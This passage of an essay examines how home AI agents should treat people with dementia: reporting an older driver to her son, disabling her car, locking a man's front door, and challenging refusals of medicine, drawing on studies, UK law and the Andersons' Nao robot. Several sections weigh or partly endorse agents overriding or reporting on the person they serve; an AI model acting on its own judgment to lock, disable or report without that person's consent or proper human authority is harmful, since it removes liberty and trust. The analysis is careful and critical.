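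But each sign can have an innocent cause. Pat may have veered onto the shoulder to avoid a pothole, and "almost missed" a stop sign means she stopped. The agent would also need to know how often other people make such mistakes, because a week of watching her son might have produced a similar list.

Even a proper road test is a weak guide to who will crash. *The trail making test as a screening instrument for driving performance* cites a study by Keall and Frith of drivers aged 80 and over. Those who failed a road test were 1.7 times as likely to be in a crash involving injury over the next two years. Yet 98.8% of them had no such crash. In other words, about 12 in every 1,000 drivers who failed had an injury crash, and if the comparison is with those who passed, about 7 in every 1,000 of those did:

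12 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 7

Taking the car from 1,000 people who failed would keep about 12 of them out of an injury crash during those two years. The other 988 would lose their cars even though they would not have had an injury crash. Some of those who failed may have driven less afterwards, in which case the true danger was higher. The paper compares the added risk to that of driving with 0.08% alcohol in the blood, the legal limit in England and most US states. Most people are happy to ban driving above that limit, but a drinker can drive again the next day, while Pat might lose her car for good.

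A dementia diagnosis does not establish whether someone can drive safely either. *The Older Driver with Cognitive Impairment* cites a 2005 study in which 85% of people with very mild Alzheimer's and 76% of those with mild Alzheimer's passed a road test, although an evidence review from 2000 had concluded that drivers with mild dementia were unsafe. Studies linking medical and licensing records have not found more crashes among drivers diagnosed with dementia, according to *The Medical Referral Process and Motor-Vehicle Crash Risk for Drivers with Dementia*. That could be because the worst drivers had already lost their licences.

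### Doctors who report unfit drivers

In the UK, drivers are legally responsible for telling the licensing agency, the DVLA in Great Britain, about any condition that may affect their safety at the wheel. The General Medical Council's *Confidentiality* tells doctors to remind patients of this duty. If an unfit patient's refusal to stop driving "exposes others to a risk of death or serious harm", the doctor may have to inform the agency without the patient's consent, according to the guidance as quoted in Road Safety GB's *Updated guidelines remind doctors of duty to protect the public* (2017).

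For *Reporting Requirements, Confidentiality, and Legal Immunity for Physicians*, Tran and Lee (2024) checked the laws and licensing offices of all 50 US states in late 2022. Six states required doctors to report some medically impaired drivers, and reporting was voluntary in the other 44. Four of the six limited the requirement mainly to conditions that cause lapses of consciousness, while Oregon and Pennsylvania also included problems such as memory loss and poor sight. A Pennsylvania doctor has ten days to report and could face a criminal conviction for failing to. A report often leads to a re-examination, after which the licensing office can leave the licence unchanged, restrict it or suspend it.

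The Netherlands offers a middle course. According to *Driving and dementia*, which describes the rules as of 2014, a driver with dementia who did well enough in a specialist examination and an expert driving assessment could keep her licence temporarily, usually for no more than five years.

Relying on drivers to declare a dementia diagnosis is likely to miss many cases. Qian and Chen (2025), in *The Undoing of a Diagnosis*, matched American insurance claims to survey interviews and found that 41% of people with a dementia diagnosis did not report it to the interviewer. The figure was 66% among those who answered for themselves. Some may have forgotten the diagnosis or never heard it clearly. No licence was at stake in these interviews, so drivers are unlikely to be more forthcoming with a licensing agency.

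#### Does reporting make roads safer?

Warning individual patients that they are unfit to drive seems to reduce crashes. CBS News' *Fewer Crashes When Doctors Report Unfit Drivers* (2012) describes a University of Toronto study in which patients had 45% fewer serious crashes in the year after an official warning. Patients may also have driven less because they were ill, so the warning may not explain the whole drop. The warnings were also associated with a significant increase in depression.

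Laws requiring doctors to report patients seem less effective. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a study of nearly 137,000 drivers hospitalised after crashes, 4% of whom had dementia. That share was no lower in states with such laws. A reporting law has little effect if doctors ignore it, and *Computer-Based Driving in Dementia Decision Tool With Mail Support* notes that many doctors avoid discussing driving and do not report patients, partly to protect the doctor-patient relationship.

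Claims Journal (2018) reports that the study of hospital patients did link vision tests and in-person licence renewal to fewer crashes among drivers with dementia. IBTimes UK's *Could Your Eyesight Cost You Your Driving Licence?* (2026) describes a plan under which nearly six million drivers in Britain aged 70 and over could face regular eye tests, though the government has not announced the final arrangements. Such a rule singles nobody out, which would have suited the proud mother-in-law. But an eye test could easily miss Pat's problem if she saw the green light clearly and stopped anyway.

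#### Does it keep patients away?

The General Medical Council opposes mandatory reporting. Its statement, *Reporting concerns to the DVLA*, argues that the public benefits from a confidential medical service and that eroding patients' trust could have wider effects.

Some evidence supports this fear. Wachtel's *Laws requiring doctors to report a dementia diagnosis to the DMV* describes a study of more than 223,000 primary care clinicians. It compared four states that require doctors to report dementia (California, Delaware, Oregon and Pennsylvania) with states that require drivers to report themselves and states that require neither. Dinerstein's *Driving with Dementia* reports that the probability of a clinician underdiagnosing dementia was 12.4% in the four states, compared with 7.8% and 7.7% in the other two groups.

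The first group has only four states, so something else about them could explain the gap. The study also can't show whether patients are hiding their symptoms or doctors are avoiding diagnoses they would have to report. Either way, people with dementia would go without help. Pat's agent could create a similar problem. If she learns that it reports her driving, she may switch it off before driving or take an older car it can't monitor.

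### What Pat's agent should do

The agent should have told Pat about the shoulder and the stop sign the same day, once she had parked and was alone. By the following week she may have forgotten them, so her claim that the green light was a one-time incident could be an honest mistake. Correcting her in front of her son while she drives is humiliating, and it distracts her when her attention may already be failing.

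The remark could do more than embarrass Pat, because she and her son are on their way to a doctor. *Computer-Based Driving in Dementia Decision Tool With Mail Support* describes an Ontario study in which dementia experts decided whether to report patients in 26 hypothetical cases. Caregivers' concern and a poor result on a clock-drawing test accounted for 62% of the variation in the experts' decisions. If her son tells the doctor about the two recent incidents, he may therefore start a process that ends with Pat losing her licence.

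At some point, the agent should tell him anyway. The British rule for doctors is a sensible model. Under a similar rule, the agent would tell him only if Pat knew about the problem, kept driving, and exposed others to a risk of death or serious harm. One bad week probably does not meet that standard, but running a red light after several private warnings probably would.

The agent doesn't know enough to recommend that Pat stop driving for good. It has better grounds to recommend a road test with a qualified assessor. If Pat passes, she has an answer for her son. If she fails, the advice comes from someone with some authority, which seems to be what the mother-in-law needed. Tran and Lee cite a study in which most older drivers thought doctors, rather than licensing offices or the police, should decide when someone loses a licence. The agent should also work out how Pat would get to the shops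 and her friends without the car, and what that would cost, before she has to decide.

Disabling the car is much harder to defend. A licensing authority examines the driver before it takes away her licence, but an agent that stops the engine from starting does so without an examination. The lockout could also stop her son from driving her to hospital. If the authority has already withdrawn her licence and she keeps forgetting that it has, the agent would only be enforcing the authority's properly made decision, and it could still let other people drive.

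A short delay in an emergency is a different case. Suppose Pat gets into the car at three in the morning and cannot say where she is going. The agent could keep the engine off for a few minutes while it phones her son, much as a friend might hold on to a drunk man's keys. The agent should never cut the engine of a moving car.

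## Locking the door

An agent that locks Pat's front door restricts her more than one that disables her car, because it also stops her walking to the shops. It locks the door mostly to protect the person inside.

Felix has memory impairment, and his wife Veronica is out buying groceries. He has wandered off a few times before, and each time someone has found him. The agent locks the front door. Felix tries it and can't get it open, and the agent messages Veronica that he has just tried to leave.

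### A scene without reactions

Chang and colleagues report no reactions to this scene, and nothing else in their results concerns a locked door. Yet the scene is one of their two sample storyboards, and their sample interview questions include whether an agent should enforce restrictions when a caregiver is not at home. This is a pity, because most of the people with memory problems in the study lived with their caregivers, as Felix does, so they were unusually well placed to answer.

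Perhaps few of them saw the scene, since the pairs got through only 3.5 storyboards on average. The healthy participants saw only healthy characters, so if their set included this scene, it presumably showed a healthy man locked in his own house. Hardly anyone would accept that, and their answers would be little help in judging Felix's case.

In the companion study, Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024) used 25 storyboards to interview 38 people about whom an agent should work for. Physical safety was one of the six topics, but the lead researcher's summary doesn't mention a locked door. It does report that people in early decline were willing to trade privacy for safety and for a lighter load on their caregivers. That suggests they might accept a location tracker. It is much weaker evidence about a lock, which takes away Felix's freedom to go out.

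People in early decline also wanted the agent to decide as their caregiver would, but caregivers disagree about how much it should decide. In the storyboard study, a 20-year-old man who looks after his mother wanted to make the final choice himself, while a 65-year-old husband thought a sufficiently intelligent bot should take part in decisions. The son would probably want a call before the agent locked anything, but the husband might let it go ahead.

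The researchers do seem interested in the question, since Reig lists keeping a home's exits from opening among the restrictions the wider project covers. A fairly inexpensive vignette experiment could answer the question by varying what the agent does, how long Veronica is away, and whether Felix agreed to the lock beforehand. It should present the scene to people with memory problems and to their caregivers separately, because Felix may find it hard to object to the lock in front of the person who wants it.

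### Less restrictive steps

Under the Mental Capacity Act, anyone acting for a person who lacks decision-making capacity must consider whether a less restrictive act would achieve the purpose as effectively. Veronica would therefore have to consider gentler steps, though she wouldn't have to rely on one that doesn't work. The agent in the storyboard tries nothing gentler first. It locks the door while Felix is still walking towards it, when he might only be fetching the post.

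The agent could **talk to Felix**, telling him that Veronica is at the shop and will be back at four, and offering to call her. That may be enough if he was going to look for her. It could also ask where he is going. A man who says he is posting a letter, and can explain how he will get home, may be able to decide for himself to go out. Talking imposes almost nothing on Felix, but it fails if he forgets the answer before he reaches the door or is frightened by hearing a voice when no one is there. A recording of Veronica might calm him more than a synthetic voice. The agent should not imitate her, because he might go looking for her in the next room.

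**The agent could alert someone.** In the storyboard, Veronica gets a message only after the door is locked. If she heard earlier, she could phone Felix herself, but she may be 20 minutes away with a full trolley. A neighbour who can be at the gate in two minutes would be more useful. The drawbacks are that the neighbour learns about Felix's condition and Veronica can't shop in peace. False alarms are another problem. A 72-year-old man in Chang and colleagues' study had worn a fall detector in bed, and his family called whenever he hit it by mistake. If Veronica gets a message every time Felix walks down the hall, she will soon stop reading them, so the agent should wait until he opens the door.

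Felix could go out wearing a watch that reports his location. He would get his walk, which is presumably what he wants, and he would be easier to find if he got lost. But the watch wouldn't keep him from stepping in front of a car, and it would be useless if he left it on the bedside table. It would also record where he goes. Tracking restricts his movement less than a delayed door does but intrudes more on his privacy, and "least restrictive" doesn't settle which he would mind more. A sensible compromise is to keep his location hidden unless he leaves his usual area or stays out longer than usual.

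The loss of privacy also depends on what would happen without the tracker. *Considering 'deprivation of liberty' in a family home setting after AGNI* (Kitzinger, 2026) describes a court case about a severely disabled woman in her twenties who had a camera above her bed. A carer in another room watched her on a tablet at night. The judge asked whether the alternative was for carers to sit in the bedroom staring at her, which would be more intrusive. If Felix had no tracker, his wife might never let him out of her sight.

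The agent could delay opening the door for two minutes while it explains why and calls the neighbour. This gives someone a chance to get to Felix before he reaches the road, but he may decide the door is broken and try a window. The delay only makes sense if someone can come within those two minutes, since otherwise it annoys him and achieves nothing.

Locking the door stops Felix from leaving through it, if the lock works. But he is alone, nobody has told him why the door won't open, and he may panic. He also can't easily let in a neighbour who comes to help. A lock makes it easier to ignore why he wants to leave, which might be that he hasn't been outside all week. Because nothing visibly goes wrong, Veronica's half hour at the shop could gradually become an afternoon. The gentler steps end naturally when Felix sits down again or someone joins him, but the lock needs a set condition for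 opening, such as the neighbour's arrival.

### What a lock adds, and the risk of fire

A lock looks much better compared with doing nothing than compared with the gentler steps. Suppose there are 10,000 households like Felix and Veronica's. In each, the husband would go out alone ten times a year, and one in 5,000 of these outings would end in serious harm, so 20 people would be seriously harmed each year. Suppose also that in two of the households a fire starts while the husband is alone and he can escape only through the front door, and that talking to him and alerting a neighbour would prevent 85% of the harm outdoors.

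| What the agent does | Harmed outdoors | Trapped in a fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Talks to him and alerts a neighbour | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Locks the door, which stays locked in a fire | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Locks the door, which opens in nine fires out of ten | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

These numbers are invented, and the risks vary a lot between a cottage on a main road and a flat with a porter. But they show how little a crude lock may add. It cuts the total from 20 to 2, while the neighbour alone cuts it to 3. If the neighbour prevented 95% of the harm instead of 85%, only one person would be harmed outdoors, and the lock would be the more dangerous choice because it stays shut in a fire.

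A lock that usually opens in a fire does best on this count. However, to prevent the last three injuries outdoors, it would have to stop people from leaving 100,000 times a year, or about 33,000 times for each injury. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much it distresses them. It may be acceptable if Felix shrugs and goes back to his chair, but it probably isn't if he spends half an hour pulling at the handle.

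The risk of fire also depends on what else the agent does. A 64-year-old woman with memory problems told Chang and colleagues that she had run her coffee machine without the pot under it. A similar lapse with a pan of oil could set the kitchen on fire. Reig's project also covers agents that disable a stove. An agent should at least switch off the stove before locking someone in.

The door must then open when a smoke alarm sounds, or when the alarm, the internet connection or the agent fails. Locksmiths call an electric lock "fail-safe" if it opens when the power goes off and "fail-secure" if it stays locked. A fail-safe lock would leave the house open to burglars in a power cut, but a family can recover from a burglary. A simple inside handle that always works would be safer still, though Felix would probably learn to use it, and the lock would then only delay him.

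### Restraint at home in England and Wales

The Mental Capacity Act treats any restriction of a person's freedom of movement as restraint, whether or not the person resists. So locking the door would count as restraint even if Felix never tried to open it.

The Act protects a caregiver from liability for restraining someone only if she takes reasonable steps to establish whether he lacks capacity for the decision, and reasonably believes that he does and that restraint is in his best interests. She must also reasonably believe that restraint is necessary to prevent harm to him, and it must be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm. Felix's memory impairment and earlier disappearances don't establish that he lacks the capacity to decide to go for a walk this afternoon. If he has that capacity, the protection doesn't apply, and locking him in could be false imprisonment,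 a civil wrong.

It is also hard to justify an agent locking the door every time as proportionate. Someone has always found Felix, which suggests that most of his outings are not very dangerous. A lock might be proportionate on an icy night but excessive on a warm afternoon when the neighbours are in their gardens.

#### When restraint becomes a deprivation of liberty

Some confinement is severe enough to be a "deprivation of liberty" under Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Such confinement is lawful only if it follows a legal procedure, and the person has a right to a speedy court review. For someone living at home, the procedure is to apply to a court, usually the Court of Protection, which handles cases about people who lack capacity.

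The legal boundary between restraint and deprivation of liberty changed in June 2026. Since 2014, courts had applied the "acid test" from *Cheshire West*. A person who lacked capacity to decide on his care was deprived of liberty if he was under continuous supervision and control and was not free to leave. Felix could easily have met that test, because his wife rarely left him and an agent took over when she did.

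On 2 June 2026 the UK Supreme Court unanimously overruled *Cheshire West* in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026). Courts must now consider the person's whole situation, including the type, duration, effects and manner of the restrictions, and no single factor decides the matter. In borderline cases, asking how close the situation is to imprisonment in a cell helps.

Several parts of the judgment support locking the door. Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026) point out in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* that the court gave locked care home doors, used to stop people who can't look after themselves from wandering into the street, as an example of a "fairly limited" restriction. A protective purpose also counts against finding a deprivation of liberty. When someone lives at home in accordance with his wishes, it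 takes more severe restrictions than elsewhere, such as a combination of restraint, medication and seclusion, to deprive him of his liberty.

Someone without legal capacity can now validly consent to confinement, which the old test did not allow, if they have a basic understanding of their living arrangements and show that they accept them. Nobody should infer consent if there is serious doubt. The Department of Health and Social Care's guidance on the ruling, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), lists attempts to leave among the signs of objection and warns that compliance does not automatically mean consent.

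This makes the agent's messages more important than they look, because each report that Felix has tried to leave is a dated record of a possible objection. If the messages stop after three months, Veronica would have to find out whether he has come to accept the lock or has learned that the door never opens.

Felix's objection is less clear. Much of the judgment concerns whether people are happy with where they live, and a court could reasonably treat him as content with his home but angry that he can't go out. He is also locked in alone, while residents of a locked care home have staff and company. Isolation is one of the factors a court must consider, so the care home example helps Veronica less than it first seems to.

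Locking Felix in during a single half-hour shopping trip would very probably not be a deprivation of liberty. It might well be one if Veronica worked full time and the agent locked him in alone for eight hours a day while he kept trying the handle.

Article 5 also applies only if the state bears some responsibility. The couple might have bought the lock themselves without any official knowing. But Kelly and colleagues note that the state can become responsible once public officials are on notice that a private person is depriving someone of liberty. The legal position could therefore change if a social worker visited and saw the lock, or if a local authority supplied the locks, as Hefei supplies door sensors.

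#### How judges have applied the new test

The early rulings show that locked doors alone do little to determine whether someone is deprived of their liberty. Mental Health Law Online's *Re AR (Whether restrictions amount to a deprivation of liberty)* (2026) summarises the case of a man who lived behind locked external doors and a locked garden gate, with cameras, window restrictors and 24-hour one-to-one support. The judge found no deprivation of liberty. In *Oxfordshire County Council v P* (Owens, 2026), a woman in supported living also had locked external doors, and the judge thought it very likely that she was confined there. She had given confused answers about where she wanted to live, so her consent was in doubt.

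| Person | Restrictions | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| AR, a man of 25 in a care placement | Locked doors and gate, constant supervision, cameras | Not deprived of liberty |
| Woman in her twenties, in an annex to the family home | Constant supervision, cameras | Not deprived of liberty |
| P, a woman in her mid-twenties in supported living | Locked doors, door sensors, no outings alone | Very likely confined, consent in doubt |

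Owens also considered what would happen if the woman went back to live with her grandmother. She would still face locked doors and close supervision, though the judge noted that locked external doors are not uncommon in private homes. The legal status of such restrictions can depend on how the person living under them feels. If she settled there, she would probably be consenting, and so would probably not be deprived of her liberty.

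All three have serious learning disabilities and are decades younger than Felix. The woman in the annex uses a wheelchair and could not leave without help, and the Official Solicitor, who represented her, argued that she had no liberty to be deprived of. That reasoning would not apply to Felix, who can leave without help and was on his way out.

*HM v Switzerland* concerned someone closer to Felix in age, an elderly woman whom the authorities had placed in a care home because of serious neglect. She objected at first but later agreed to stay, and she could move about freely and see other people. The European Court of Human Rights found no deprivation of liberty. That outcome resembles the new British approach, but in the Swiss case there was a formal order before the woman moved, which gave her a decision to contest. Felix has no such order to contest, even though his door doesn't open.

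#### Fewer independent checks

The new test spares many families a court process that could be slow and upsetting, and it gives weight to the views of people the old test largely ignored. Its main drawback is that fewer people will have someone independent checking on their confinement. In New Law Journal, the charities Mencap, Mind and the National Autistic Society warn that abuse and neglect could more easily "go unnoticed behind closed doors". The Supreme Court answered that other rights and care laws still require reviews.

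Some judges are uneasy as well. Kitzinger reports that the judge in the annex case reached his conclusion with considerable reluctance and called the arguments "deeply philosophically difficult". He still suggested that the case needed at least one review, because the restrictions were so intensive and the woman's future care plan was uncertain. The Official Solicitor was concerned that the local authority would otherwise do no more than an annual care review and any safeguarding work. The same judge was scathing about the Supreme Court's ruling in the case of AR. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deprivation of liberty* says that case is going straight to the Court of Appeal, so how courts apply the test may change again.

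Felix might not get even an annual review if he receives no public care. Someone other than Veronica, perhaps his doctor or a social worker, should review the lock every few months, using the record of how often it closed and what he did next. Without a set review date, a lock fitted after one bad week could still be in use years later, even if he no longer tries to go out or a neighbour has offered to sit with him.

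### Who is responsible when software turns the lock?

If Veronica locked the door herself, she would have to justify it. She would know whether it was snowing, whether Felix seemed confused, and whether she was leaving him for ten minutes or two hours. When the agent locks it, her only decision may have been to tick a box in an app months earlier. The law's conditions concern what a person reasonably believes, and software can't be sued or punished, so people and companies have to be responsible.

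Responsibility should fall largely on whoever controls the part that went wrong. The company decides whether walking down the hall is enough to trigger the lock, and whether the door opens in a power cut. Veronica can't inspect either, and it would be unfair for the terms of service to make her responsible for them. But she does control how long she stays out and whether she ignores messages. If she leaves Felix locked in for a day and the lock works properly, she can't blame the company. The protection in the Mental Capacity Act doesn't cover negligence.

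Responsibility can be unclear in human care too. In the annex case, one company ran the night care, another ran the day care, and the parents provided about 85 hours a week between them without a written plan. After two years of proceedings, the judge was still asking what the care plan was. A camera had also recorded a night carer asleep. An agent wouldn't fall asleep, but the family could see that the carer had, and her employer could give her a warning. If an agent misreads a smoke alarm, the family may never learn why unless the company behind it has to keep the records and hand them over.

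One way to keep a person responsible is to have Veronica approve each lock. The agent would tell her that Felix is at the door, what he has said and what the weather is like, and she would choose. This is better than relying on a box ticked in March, though it puts her in a hard position at the checkout. She will also be tempted to press "lock" every time, because she would blame herself for an accident outdoors but would hardly notice if Felix spent the afternoon frustrated.

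The agent also needs a rule for when Veronica doesn't answer. The door should then open after a short delay, with the neighbour on the way and the tracker on. This will sometimes let Felix walk into danger, and a family beside a motorway could reasonably want a longer delay. But if nobody can be reached to decide whether he must stay in or to let him out, he should not be alone behind a locked door, and Veronica needs someone to sit with him while she shops.

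## When the person refuses: medicine, food and drink

Forcing medicine on someone goes further than locking a door to keep Felix from going out, because it puts something she has refused into her body. Few agents at home could do this physically. They are more likely to keep reminding her, argue with her, tell her doctor, or decline to bring her a drink.

Suppose the widow's doctor has prescribed a blood thinner to prevent a stroke, and one morning she tells her agent that she isn't going to take it. The medicine dispenser that did best in Wrigley's survey told caregivers about missed doses. A person who misses a dose may only have forgotten it, but the widow has decided not to take hers.

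### Forcing medicine on a patient

Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, in *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (2023), studied the most extreme response to a refusal, medicating the patient by force. They wrote a story set in 2035 about a hospital patient in compulsory treatment who refuses medicine. The chief physician has told the nurse, Lena, that the patient must take it, but Lena knows that it isn't absolutely necessary. Versions of the story differ in whether Lena is an experienced human nurse or an advanced robot, and in whether she forces the patient to take the medicine or defies the doctor and leaves the patient alone.

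An anthropologist first read the version with the forceful robot to 30 people, aged 80 on average, in nine residential homes in southern Finland. The most common reactions were aversion and fear, mainly because the patient had lost control. Many residents were so absorbed by this that they forgot the nurse was a robot. Those who still handled most of their daily activities felt more threatened than a few who needed a lot of care and supposed they would get used to anything. People who live at home with an agent are probably more like the more independent residents.

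The residents disagreed about whether a human nurse would have been better. Some thought it was worse for a human to use force, because she would know what she was doing. Many others said a human could at least explain herself or go back to the doctor and ask what the order meant. The interviews took place in 2017 and 2018, and software can now discuss a prescription and ring the surgery, which would answer part of this objection. Those abilities wouldn't satisfy one 85-year-old man, who trusted a human more because a human was "a mammal like me".

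#### Four experiments

In the experiments, each person read one version of the story and rated the nurse's action on ten statements, such as "The nurse's actions were morally right". The score was the average rating, from 1 to 7, with higher scores meaning more approval. People generally approved more of a nurse who respected the refusal. A robot that did so scored about as well as a human, but a robot that used force scored clearly lower than a human who did the same, so a general dislike of robots can't explain the difference.

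The last three experiments each added a detail that might explain the gap away:

| Participants | Added detail | How much lower the robot scored for using force | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 library visitors in Espoo | None | 0.97 points | 3% |
| 981 people online | Nurse is competent | 0.58 | 2% |
| | Nurse is incompetent | 0.68 | |
| 267 library visitors in Helsinki | Patient is alive the next day | 0.56 | 3% |
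| | Patient dies the next day | 0.70 | |
| 500 people online | A human or an AI doctor gives the order | About 0.7 | 6% |

The last column gives partial eta squared for the combination of nurse and decision. This is the share of the variation in ratings that the combination explains, after excluding variation explained by the other factors. The shares are small, but a gap of 0.6 points is roughly half a standard deviation, which most psychologists would call a medium effect.

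The paper reports a gap of 1.44 for the last experiment, which is probably the sum of the gaps under the two kinds of doctor. Otherwise, people's answers would have varied about twice as much as in the other experiments. The paper gives a total of 2,150 participants, but the samples in the table add up to about 1,880.

The first check was whether people marked the robot down because they assumed it was bad at its job. Some versions described the nurse as precise and praised by colleagues, and others as constantly making mistakes. Competence made a large difference to the ratings overall, but the robot scored lower than the human for using force either way. An incompetent human nurse scored 0.35 points higher for obeying the doctor than for defying him, presumably because people didn't trust her judgement. The robot's ratings showed no such reversal.

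The second check was whether the outcome affected people's ratings. In half the stories, the patient died the next day of a sudden illness, with no stated link to the medicine. In those stories, people rated both nurses lower, whatever the nurse had decided, and no longer preferred a human nurse who had respected the refusal to one who had used force. A company whose agent accepts refusals should therefore expect some blame if a customer dies soon afterwards, even if the cause is unrelated.

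Finally, some versions had an AI doctor give the order, to test whether people objected to a robot passing on a human's instructions or to a process with no human in it. The gap was about the same whether the doctor was human or AI. People approved of defiance more when the doctor was an AI, and most when a robot nurse defied the AI doctor.

#### What the experiments leave uncertain

Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people sometimes prefer robots that put moral principles such as autonomy above orders. This goes a little beyond the evidence, because the nurse in the story also has a medical reason to defy the doctor, which is that the medicine isn't essential. One of the Finnish residents, an 83-year-old woman, objected to the use of force for this reason. If the patient would have died without the medicine, people might have preferred an obedient robot.

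The statements also favour the nurse who backs down. Several are about respect for the patient's rights and consideration for the patient's mental well-being, and a nurse who uses force will score low on those almost by definition. This affects the comparison between using force and backing down more than the one between robot and human, which has a different weakness. The human "decides" to use force while the robot "calculates" that force is better, and the colder verb may account for some of the robot's lower score.

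The average age of participants in the four experiments ranged from 29 to 42, so they were mostly judging how a nurse should treat somebody else. The residents were old enough to imagine themselves as the patient, but they heard only the story with the forceful robot, so their interviews can't establish whether older people judge robots more harshly than humans.

### A nurse who insists without using force

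A later online experiment used a gentler version of the Lena scenario that is closer to the widow's case. The patient lives at home, has a physical health problem but no cognitive one, and refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena explains either the benefits of taking it or the harm of not taking it. She then says either that she respects the decision or that she doesn't accept it and the patient will have to take the medicine. Lena is either a human or a robot, which makes eight versions in total.

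The researchers analysed the answers of 524 people, most of them Brazilian or Portuguese, who each read one version. The participants came through social networks and acquaintances, averaged 39 years of age, and were mostly women with degrees. They rated Lena from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Rating | Lena respects the refusal | Lena does not accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Morally acceptable | 5.16 | 4.54 |
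| Warm | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| Competent | 4.83 | 5.14 |
| Trustworthy | 5.11 | 5.37 |

As in the Finnish-led experiments, people found it more acceptable to respect the refusal. Lena's decision had its largest effect on warmth, accounting for about a quarter of the variation, and people rated her warmer when she respected the refusal. But they rated her slightly more competent and trustworthy when she insisted. Insisting made her more trusted only when she had explained the benefits of the medicine (5.54 against 5.01). When she had described the harm of refusing it, her decision made no difference to trust. The effect on trust was small, so it isn't a strong reason to write an agent's script one way or the other.

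The two projects produced different results about robots. In this experiment, participants found the robot's actions as acceptable as the human's, even when it kept insisting after the patient refused. The most likely explanation is that this Lena only talks. People may object more to a robot overpowering a patient than to a nurse doing so, yet see little difference between the two when they only argue. Earlier research that Laakasuo and colleagues cite also found that people's views depended on whether a care robot repeated its request or used force, and on how ill the patient was.

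Other differences could matter too. Unlike the patient at home, the Finnish patient was in hospital for compulsory treatment. The human nurse in the later story also followed instructions from an AI system, which made her more like the robot, although Laakasuo and colleagues' last experiment suggests this wouldn't have closed the gap. A fairly inexpensive experiment that varied force and insistence within one story could settle the question.

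Participants held the human Lena more responsible for her decision than the robot (4.44 against 3.30). The Finnish residents were adamant that the robot was not responsible, and two thirds of them blamed the supervising doctor or the programmer. So if an agent persuades the widow to take a tablet that harms her, her family will look for a person to blame, and if the company has named nobody as responsible, they will probably blame the doctor.

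### A robot that decides when to call the doctor

In *Robot Be Good*, published in Scientific American, computer scientist Michael Anderson and philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson describe how they programmed a robot to deal with refusals like the widow's. The robot, a small humanoid called Nao, was programmed to find a patient, bring her medicine, talk to her, and email an overseer, typically a doctor. To their knowledge, it was the first robot to use an ethical principle to determine its actions.

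The robot weighs three duties. It should help the patient get the benefit of the medicine, prevent the harm that missing it might cause, and respect her autonomy. Reminding her too often or telling the doctor too soon violates the third duty. Philosophers call such duties "prima facie duties", meaning each normally binds but can give way to another.

Every possible action gets a score on each duty, positive if it satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. Slides published by Internet2 (2017) describe a later version of the robot, in which a warning scores −1 for respect for autonomy and a notification scores −2. That version has seven duties, including staying ready for work, so the robot also has to decide when to charge its battery.

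Anderson and Anderson (2014) explain in *GenEth* that the program compares two actions by subtracting the scores of one from the scores of the other, duty by duty. It then checks the differences against a principle, which is a list of minimum differences that make the first action preferable, rather than adding them into a total. The Andersons had proved earlier that fixed weights for each duty can't capture how the duties interact.

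The program learns the principle from cases in which ethicists agree on the right answer. It starts by treating every action as preferable to every other, then raises the minimum differences until the principle gives the right answer in every case and never the wrong one. For refusals of treatment, the Andersons used scores from −2 to 2, which left 18 possible cases. The program learned from four of them and got the other 14 right. The robot's principle is to challenge a refusal if accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely damage the patient's welfare.

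#### The widow's refusal in numbers

The doctor enters the time the widow should take her tablet, the greatest harm missing it could cause, and how many hours that harm would take to develop. The doctor also enters the greatest benefit of taking it and how long it would take to lose that benefit. The scores then change as the hours pass.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the doctor enters a greatest harm of 2, reached after 24 hours, and a greatest benefit of 1, which would be lost over the same period. Suppose the harm and the loss both grow steadily. After *t* hours, notifying the doctor scores +2*t*/24 for preventing harm and staying silent scores −2*t*/24, so the difference is *t*/6. The difference for benefit is half as large.

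The widow refuses her tablet at 8 a.m. The robot should notify the doctor if the harm difference reaches 1 or the benefit difference reaches 3, because the principle distinguishes between any harm and a severe loss of benefit. Another reminder intrudes less on her autonomy than a notification does, so a harm difference of 0.5 should be enough to trigger one.

| Time | Notify: harm score | Stay silent: harm score | Harm difference | Benefit difference | Autonomy difference | What the robot does |
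|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 a.m. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | Gives way for now |
| 11 a.m. | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −2 | Reminds her |
| 2 p.m. | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −2 | Emails the doctor |

If she takes the tablet at 11, the robot has no reason to email anyone. For a painkiller, the doctor might enter no harm and a benefit of 1. The benefit difference could then never exceed 2, so the robot would permanently accept her refusal. According to AZoRobotics, the real robot similarly backs off if the medicine is a painkiller, but may insist or report the patient if the medicine is essential.

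If the greatest harm is *M* and takes *H* hours to develop, the robot notifies the doctor after *H*/(2*M*) hours. Here that is 24 ÷ 4 = 6 hours. If the doctor had entered 48 hours, the email would have gone out at 8 p.m. instead of 2 p.m. So the time at which the robot bypasses the widow and notifies the doctor depends heavily on a number that a busy doctor might type in without much thought.

#### What the method assumes

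The doctor enters the worst harm that could happen but cannot enter how likely it is. Missing doses of a blood thinner can lead to a stroke, but missing one tablet very rarely does. A doctor who enters the worst case will get an email about almost every refusal. If the doctor instead enters a lower level of harm because a stroke is unlikely, the next doctor may not use the scale the same way. Anderson and Anderson recognise that probability matters, but leave it to other parts of the system that work out the scores.

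The method is also applied to each dose separately. If a medicine protects her slowly over years, missing any single dose does almost no harm, so the robot could accept her refusal every morning until she had stopped taking the medicine altogether.

The biggest assumption is that ethicists agree. To test this, Anderson and Anderson asked five ethicists 28 questions from four areas, including medication reminders and driving. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and the program's answer never differed from the majority's. However, one of the five worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that ethicist, the figure is 95 out of 112, or 85%. About 60% of the questions were also cases the program had learned from.

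Disagreement was greatest over whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind about treatment or accept the refusal as final. Anderson and Anderson reply that a machine is less likely to work in such a sensitive area, and they think machines shouldn't make decisions where ethicists disagree. Yet the reminder robot's principle came from the same dilemma, with "notify the doctor" in place of "try again".

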